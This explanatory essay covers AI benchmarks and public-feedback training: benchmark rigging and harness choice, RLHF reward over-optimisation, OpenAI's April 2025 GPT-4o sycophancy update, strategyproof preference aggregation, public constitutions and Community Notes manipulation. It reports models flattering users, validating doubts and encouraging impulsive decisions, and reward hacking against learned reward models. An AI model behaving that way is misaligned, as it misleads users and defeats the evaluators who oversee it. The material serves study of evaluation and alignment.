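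The choice of training data matters a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the source. Some benchmarks have no suitable training data.

Their alternative needs one example with a known answer. The model is trained first on that example, then on the test questions without their answers. It receives a reward when its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often to that question. Using a different example changed the result by less than 1 per cent. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of the questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

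Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a basic 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the published results, those versions led by about 27 per cent on average. After all the models had the same practice, the gap nearly disappeared, except for a few models such as one trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Much of the reported progress therefore seems to have come from familiarity with the task. But a user who downloads the basic model gets it without this practice, so the original lead still applies to that user. Zhang and colleagues also accept that testing models as they are is the right way to judge how they perform in use.

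Tune-before-test requires access that an evaluator often doesn't have. The evaluator can tune a model whose weights are public, but the developer of a closed model has to offer a tuning service or do the training itself. The developer may then see the training examples, which include the test questions if the evaluator uses Wang and Heckel's method. Developers could also compete to build models that improve quickly during the shared training, whether or not this helps users.

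### Bribing a benchmark

Many benchmarks combine results from dozens of datasets into one ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat each dataset as a voter who ranks the models by score. Training a model on a dataset then resembles bribing that voter to put the model first. They ask how many datasets a developer would have to train on to win, and how that number depends on how the evaluator combines the results.

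Suppose Model A scores 65 on each of ten tasks. Model B scores 62 on nine of them and 40 on the tenth, so its average is 59.8. If Model B's developer trains it on the tenth task until it scores 100, its average rises to 65.8 and it ranks first, although Model A still scores higher on nine tasks. A rule that counts how many tasks each model wins would keep Model A first.

They compared four rules on two collections of tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and has results for 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models. In their calculations, the chosen model gets a perfect score on every task its developer trains on, and its other scores stay the same.

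| Rule | Subjects a typical model needs (MMLU) | Tasks a typical model needs (BIG-Bench Hard) | Models needing five or fewer (MMLU) | Models needing five or fewer (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 | 3 | about 44 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | 2 | about 47 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 1 | about 15 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 1 | about 22 |

Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats, averaged over all tasks. Under pairwise majority, a model wins if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks, and those tasks can differ from rival to rival. Mean win rate is clearly the hardest to rig in favor of a typical model.

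The typical model, however, is far from first place, and its developer probably has little hope of winning. The last two columns are more informative about serious contenders. They include the model already in first place, which needs no training. Under mean win rate and pairwise majority, that is the only model counted for MMLU, so no challenger could take the lead by training on five subjects or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, fewer models are within five tasks of first place under pairwise majority than under mean win rate.

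Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method can always do it quickly as the number of datasets grows. This gives an evaluator little protection, because the researchers found exact answers for both collections with ordinary optimisation software, and a developer could do the same.

Like the Borda count, mean win rate can put a different model first when other models join or leave, so a developer could exploit it by entering copies. Stanford's HELM used mean win rate at first, but its 2025 edition switched to average scores partly for this reason. Pairwise majority avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. No cycle appeared at the top of either collection.

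Assuming perfect scores makes rigging look easier than it is, because training on leaked questions may raise a score only partway and can make the model worse at other tasks. The comparison between the rules is therefore more useful than the exact numbers.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also raise a model's score by changing how the test runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember.

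ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness treats models from all companies alike and lets each one carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. The runs behind the headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning, but that accounts for little of the gap between the scores.

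| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. On the public games, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with that harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. OpenAI argued that its products use these settings, so the higher score better reflects what customers get.

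This is a reasonable argument, but it applies to other companies' models too. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admitted it had made the same comparison without mentioning the difference in harness.

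The choice of harness can also change a ranking. If model A scores 60 per cent on a shared harness and 70 on its own, while model B scores 50 and 90, A leads on the shared harness and B leads when each model uses its own. A developer that picks a harness after seeing both results will naturally advertise the one that makes its model look better, even if it hasn't changed the model. An evaluator that picks after seeing the results could favour one company, even unintentionally.

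ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels. An evaluator that publishes a single ranking should announce beforehand which harness the ranking will use. If developers may use their own harness, the evaluator should also require them to submit the one their customers use. Under tune-before-test, the evaluator also needs to fix the training data and the number of steps in advance, since Wang and Heckel found that the choice of data alone can change a score by more than 16 per cent.

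## Public feedback as a training signal

A developer can also train a model directly on the public's votes and clicks. Mistakes in the feedback then affect the model's behavior as well as its ranking.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first builds a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. The developer fits these scores to raters' comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena uses to score whole models. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula assigned to the rater's choice, and the fit minimizes the total penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

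In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of comparisons can guide a lot of training.

Developers usually limit how far the language model moves from its starting point. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is zero if the model answers exactly as before. Generating 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a divergence of about 1.8.

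### Optimising the reward model too hard

The limit matters because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. Suppose raters compared answers of 100 to 400 words and mostly preferred the longer one. The reward model may then score a 2,000-word answer higher still, although most people would dislike it. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising while people like the answers less. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

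Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in 2023, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised a language model against that second model. The language model's gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the original model, then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of feedback to this picture. In their simplified model, the average quality of answers can rise by at most

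σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1 per cent, the logarithm is about 8.7. Increasing the divergence beyond 8.7 can't raise this limit any further, and it risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only from about 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations.

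They tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Arena prompts, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

Developers can also collect fresh feedback on the new answers and refit the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey reports similar declines for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

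All these experiments treat the gold model's preferences as correct. If real raters prefer flattery, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will score flattery higher too, and collecting more comparisons won't fix this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

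OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

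For example, suppose a candid answer scores 8 points on the main signal and 6 on clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on clicks.

| Weight on clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Up to a weight of 40 per cent, the candid answer still wins. Beyond that, training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

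OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave the thumbs feedback or show results for the same update without it. Outsiders therefore can't check its claim that the feedback probably made the problem worse, though the claim is plausible. OpenAI's first account also described training on this feedback as normal practice, while its second described it as an additional signal in this update.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing for several reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI gave that more weight. Such trials measure thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that wins approval by flattering people will tend to do well in them, just as it will on the new training signal.

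After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Honest feedback that misleads

The users who clicked thumbs-up were presumably sincere. Incentives for honesty wouldn't have helped, because the clicks recorded whether people liked an answer at the time, not whether it later proved good for them. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may like an encouraging answer today and regret following it six months later. The developer could ask again then, but few people would reply, and it would be hard to tell how much the answer had affected the outcome.

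Sycophancy has sources other than thumbs-up clicks. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before training on feedback. It also summarises a test in which 11 models protected users' self-image far more than people did. In 48 per cent of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took. The comparison datasets used for training rewarded this sort of behaviour.

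Raters may also have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority judgement on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that a reward model can depend heavily on which raters the developer keeps. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, though, since people who find a question difficult may answer inconsistently for good reasons.

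### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can also mislead on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have a reason to act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their feedback.

Suppose five raters have ideal answer lengths of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The mean and median are both 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.4, closer to what that rater wants, but the median stays at 5. Nobody can gain by lying when the result is the median, as in the earlier case of raters who cared only about length.

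The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, under certain conditions, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the raters' reports together with some fixed votes that the organiser chose in advance. The proof assumes that each rater has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. It also assumes that the rule uses only the reported ideal points and treats all raters alike. In the example, adding two fixed votes at 3 would move the result to 4. A developer could add such votes to favour shorter answers without giving anyone a reason to lie.

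A chatbot's behaviour has many dimensions, though, and taking the median of each one separately may not be strategyproof. It may fail, for example, if raters say how much they value brevity and detail, and the developer trains the model for whichever has the higher median.

| Rater | Value of brevity | Value of detail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 5 |
| Second | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

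Brevity wins, but the second rater prefers detail. If that rater claims not to care about brevity at all, brevity's median falls from 6 to 3 and detail wins. The lie works because the model can't maximize both brevity and detail, so lowering the median for one also affects the other.

### What a strategyproof method gives up

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about.

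They also proved that any strategyproof method for k raters will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which largely limits such methods to following one rater or picking from a fixed pair of answers. For example, ten raters might each value their own favourite answer at 1, the others' favourites at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. Following any one rater would then give an average benefit of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.9.

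This limit applies when the method has to work for every possible set of preferences and answers. With further assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues can do much better. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons.
2. Calculate a range of plausible weights for each rater, because the comparisons are noisy.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing for these ranges.
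4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of the plausible medians.

The method assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently, which rules out conflicts like the one between brevity and detail. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying scales with √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons also have to cover any behaviour a lie could lead to, not just good behaviour.

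Leaving out some smaller factors, the average loss compared with the best possible model is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater has to provide four times as many comparisons to keep the term from growing, which means eight times as many in total. Public voting sites instead have a huge number of raters who each vote only a few times.

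The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more raters join, which depends on how preferences are spread. If 60 per cent of raters value a feature at 0.1 and 40 per cent value it at −1, the median is 0.1 no matter how many raters there are, but the average is −0.34. The method would give people a feature that most of them barely want and the rest strongly dislike.

### Charging groups for their influence

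Another way to discourage exaggeration is to charge groups for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups that share one model, such as departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its size, and the developer trains the shared model to maximise the groups' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments a group can usually gain by misreporting, for instance by giving even lower scores to the answers it likes least.

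They adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, under which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose three departments value two versions of a model as follows, in thousands of dollars.

| Department | Version P | Version Q |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 9 | 4 |
| Sales | 2 | 5 |
| Support | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 13 |

The developer chooses P. Without Legal, it would have chosen Q, and the other two departments' benefits would have totaled 9 instead of 5, so Legal pays 4. Sales and Support pay nothing, because P would still win if either one were left out.

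If Sales claims that Q is worth 7 to it, Q wins by 15 to 14. Sales then pays 4, the amount Legal and Support together lose. Sales's true benefit from Q is 5, so it ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it would have got by being honest.

To calculate the payments exactly, the developer has to repeat the training once for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions from the main run instead, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which preserves it but may produce negative payments. They also show that if every score in the reward models is within ε of what the groups reported, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

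They tested the payments on models based on Llama 2, using two groups with different preferences, such as harmlessness and humour. A group that overstated its size or reported more extreme preferences than it held benefited more from the resulting model, but its payment rose by more than the benefit, so honest reporting was best in every case. The groups were simulated, and the developer chose from a set of blended models instead of training a new one each time.

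The payments don't protect against groups that work together. If Sales and Support each claim that Q is worth 10 to them, Q wins and neither pays anything, because Q would win with only one of their claims. Members of the public would also struggle to put a dollar value on a chatbot's style, and richer people could afford more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical for this kind of training.

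### Voting on one question at a time

More recent work avoids payments by ignoring how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that hold a separate vote between two possible answers to each question the model may face. An extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely, so raters gain nothing by voting dishonestly, as in a simple majority vote between two models. Raters also can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, because the votes don't record it.

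Under one such rule, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. If 60 per cent prefer one answer, the model gives it 60 per cent of the time, as if it drew a rater at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can do this at least approximately, without storing a separate model for each rater.

They also find that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind when raters label without mistakes, the questions in training match those in use, and the same few features describe everyone's preferences. The finding that raters can manipulate existing methods can still hold, because this result assumes a model that varies its answers in proportion to the votes. If the developer instead trains the model to always give the highest-scoring answer, a vote on one question can change the answer to another, and raters may again benefit from lying.

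Ignoring strength of feeling can seriously harm a minority, as with the Pell Grants. In the worst case, picking raters at random achieves almost none of the possible benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found much smaller losses in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Even so, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would have been worse off than if the model had answered at random. The raters in these datasets weren't trying to influence a model, so the results measure how much benefit the rule loses, but not how well it prevents lying.

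### Rewards that contradict every rater

Standard reward fitting can violate axioms, or basic requirements, from social choice theory even when everyone answers honestly. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. One axiom it can violate is Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition that an option everyone prefers to another must rank higher. Another requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow it.

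*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how the first violation can happen with just one rater if the overall size of the weights is limited. For example, suppose the rater gives detail a weight of 0.2 and warmth a weight of 1, and compares three answers.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Rater's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | about 1 |
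| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | about −0.01 |

The rater prefers C to B. But A has much more detail than either, so two of the three comparisons are almost entirely about detail. The fit puts nearly all its weight on detail and ranks B above C. With several raters, disagreement can have the same effect as a limit on the weights, because large scores lead to large penalties when a rater disagrees with them.

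Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum. If the reward model can give any score to any answer, the fit follows the Borda count and always satisfies Pareto optimality, though it can still contradict a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that models with less flexibility than this can still violate Pareto optimality, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of fixed width and limited weights.

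They find changing the data more promising. If the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers equally, and the differences are all the same size, a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against a consistent majority. Ge and colleagues instead proposed replacing the standard fit with a voting rule that guarantees both axioms, but this would require developers to change how they train reward models.

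The critique's practical importance is uncertain. In these examples, the misordered answers are nearly identical, so the mistake does the raters little harm. Thousands of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness. A developer would hardly want a less honest and more harmful answer to get a higher reward.

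### Arena's AutoEval

Arena now uses a reward model to rank new models before people have voted on them. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the system, called AutoEval, went live on 30 July 2026. Arena trains the reward model on millions of its users' votes, then scores a new model in four steps:

1. It takes real prompts and answers from live battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
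3. The reward model scores each pair of answers and converts the difference into the chance that a person would prefer the new model's answer.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with people's votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90 per cent of pairs more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart. Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable even with human votes. It gives no separate figure for gaps like the seven points between the two leading Gemini models in November.

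These results come from models whose developers presumably hadn't trained against AutoEval. If developers could get its scores during training, they could optimise against them, and the correlation might no longer hold. A single score for a whole model lets a developer compare versions, and Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool. A developer that tests 27 versions this way will tend to choose one that the reward model overrates. Scores for individual answers would be much more dangerous, because the developer could use them directly as a reward in training.

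Arena's description of AutoEval doesn't mention any limit on developers' queries. Secrecy would help only partly, since developers can already fit their own reward models to the votes Arena has published. LMArena has said it is good when testing and data help developers optimise for people's preferences. That is reasonable if the reward model stays accurate as developers optimise against it, but the experiments on over-optimisation suggest it may not.

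Arena could reduce the risk by giving developers only model-level scores and, as in the Ladder, changing a developer's score only after a clear improvement. It could also keep a second reward model, trained on different votes, that developers never see. If a developer's models scored well with the first reward model but worse with the second, or if their scores dropped whenever human votes arrived, Arena would have reason to suspect over-optimisation.

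None of these checks would catch flattery that voters prefer and the reward models score highly. Arena would need a test that doesn't depend on approval, such as the factual accuracy ranking it introduced in July 2026.

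## Letting the public choose the criteria

A vote between two answers doesn't record what the rater was looking for. Raters may disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot should take sides on a political question or stay neutral. Since 2023, several organisations have asked members of the public to write principles for a model to follow or criteria for judging its answers.

### Collective Constitutional AI

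Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles. During training, an AI model compares answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace some human ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans in 2023 to write a constitution of their own.

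A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that this kind of training couldn't carry out, which left 275 statements.

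Polis sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups, and here it found two. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

This is a form of bridging, which favours statements approved by people who usually disagree. Group A had about 65 per cent of the participants. Suppose 86 per cent of each group agrees with one statement, while 99 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B agree with another. Overall support is almost the same, at 86 and 85 per cent, but the first statement scores 0.74 and the second 0.59. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would be included.

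The organisers set the cut-off by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepting the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. The number of groups also matters because it affects the scores. With three groups instead of two, a statement that 86 per cent of each group supported would score only 0.64.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the process but calls it "a kind of rule by the majority". Multiplying the scores protects a minority only if it is large and distinct enough to form its own opinion group.

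Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. It matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

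The tests show that the constitution changed the model's behaviour, but they do not show how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied this. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including law lecturers, for the 84-page constitution it published in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

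### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, with about a third living in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria and wrote some of their own, but they didn't write the rules themselves. OpenAI chose the prompts, which focused on matters of opinion.

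A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50 per cent. The model had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from its training rather than from the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

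Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as the possibility that a looser rule could help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. Such risks are a good reason to keep a veto, but the veto lets OpenAI decide how much influence the public has.

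Showing people real answers can reveal disagreements that asking for principles misses. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, but they may disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. The low level of disagreement in the Polis exercise may therefore be partly due to how general the statements were.

### Global Dialogues and Weval

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, in which participants consider trade-offs and other people's views before giving their own. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that six rounds in 2025 involved over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries, while *Seminar*, a notice for a talk by one of the project's staff, says the project's report on the 2025 dialogues covered more than 6,000. The organisers balance the sample across groups and use bridging to help combine the answers.

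The Weval platform turns public priorities into tests. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what makes a chatbot politically biased. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70 per cent agreement across the political groups. In India, a related project paid workers to write and assess questions on subjects such as health care and farming, and collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages.

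The Collective Intelligence Project says that these evaluations influenced how labs tuned their models and planned releases, but it doesn't name a model that changed, so outsiders can't check the claim. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, which gives it access to developers but also a reason not to embarrass them. For 2026 it planned public rankings of truthfulness and impartiality that developers could use directly in training, though models can overfit to criteria the public chose as easily as to any others.

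### The Community Notes formula

The best-studied use of bridging is Community Notes on the social network X. Contributors write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X, then called Twitter, replaced a simple majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports less polarisation in the months after the change than in the months before, though other changes on the site could have contributed.

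Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that rater u is likely to give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating over all raters and notes.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's quality, after allowing for the other terms.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

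A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, and X normally shows a note only if its quality is above 0.40. Raters don't have to state their political views, because the computer works out viewpoints from the ratings alone, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains.

Suppose the overall average is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient, and 900 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 while 100 have a viewpoint of +0.5.

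| | Larger camp finds it helpful | Smaller camp finds it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 90% | −1 | 0.33 |
| Second note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.63 |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. It attributes the larger camp's enthusiasm to a shared viewpoint, so X wouldn't show the note, even though 90 per cent of raters found it helpful. X would show the second note, which has less support overall but equal support in both camps. The real calculation also pulls all the values towards zero, so notes with few ratings score lower.

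X's system measures viewpoint along a single dimension, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Selvam and colleagues say this dimension usually corresponds to political orientation, and that adding more dimensions could make the system bridge differences in tone or humour instead. For AI criteria, a single dimension could easily miss important disagreements, such as those between people who speak different languages.

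### False agreement and missing notes

Bridging makes it harder to win by numbers alone, but a manipulator can fake agreement between opposing sides. Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts that first built up opposing voting records and then supported the same note. Fewer than ten added ratings per note could push 7 to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median quality scores over the threshold, depending on how widely the accounts' viewpoints could vary. A "not helpful" rating can also occasionally raise a note's score, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

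Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern there. They tested only the core formula, on stored data, without X's other defences against coordinated accounts. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

X has since added a defence based on sampling. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's quality from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. Manipulators can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so they need many more accounts. If X asked 1 per cent of contributors to rate each note, manipulators would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000.

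Stopping a note from appearing is easier. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated notes of known quality. When about 20 per cent of raters coordinated against helpful notes from one side, none of those notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. When raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent of raters could suppress at least 90 per cent of the notes they targeted.

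In most simulations, the system left out more than 40 per cent of helpful notes even when everyone rated honestly. It left out only about 1 per cent in a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, so having too few ratings per note seems to cause much of the problem.

The real system also publishes few notes. In data up to January 2025, about 60 per cent of ratings were "helpful", but 7.9 per cent of notes were displayed as helpful and 88 per cent still needed more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears. Many of the unpublished notes may have been bad, so these figures don't show how many useful notes X failed to publish.

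When an AI principle fails under bridging, the developer decides the matter. A group that likes the developer's current rule can therefore keep it by preventing agreement on a replacement, even without winning support for the rule itself.

### Who takes part

Organised groups have the most influence when anyone can join. In the Polis example, a statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scored 0.74. If everyone had voted on it, about ten extra people in the smaller group could have brought it below the cut-off by disagreeing. The average statement received only about 140 votes, so two or three extra people might have been enough.

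Random selection prevents a group from sending more than its share. A campaign with 10,000 members among roughly 260 million American adults would average 0.04 members in a random sample of 1,000. But people can decline an invitation, and those who accept are likely to be more interested in AI and have more free time. Paying participants helps by making it easier for people with jobs or children to take part. Without random selection, payment also attracts people who join for the money and click carelessly. Payment should depend on attendance rather than answers, so that participants have no reason to guess what the organiser wants.

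The Polis exercise did not select participants at random from the whole population. The organisers recruited them through a survey company and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, who will also be affected by it. They added the screening because participants in an unscreened trial run had given poor data.

### Who writes the questions

Whoever controls the questions can influence the result without changing any votes. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Even if everyone votes honestly, a developer can get whichever result it prefers by choosing the order of the votes. To get A, it can first hold a vote between B and C, then put the winner, B, against A. To get C, it can start with A against B, then put the winner, A, against C.

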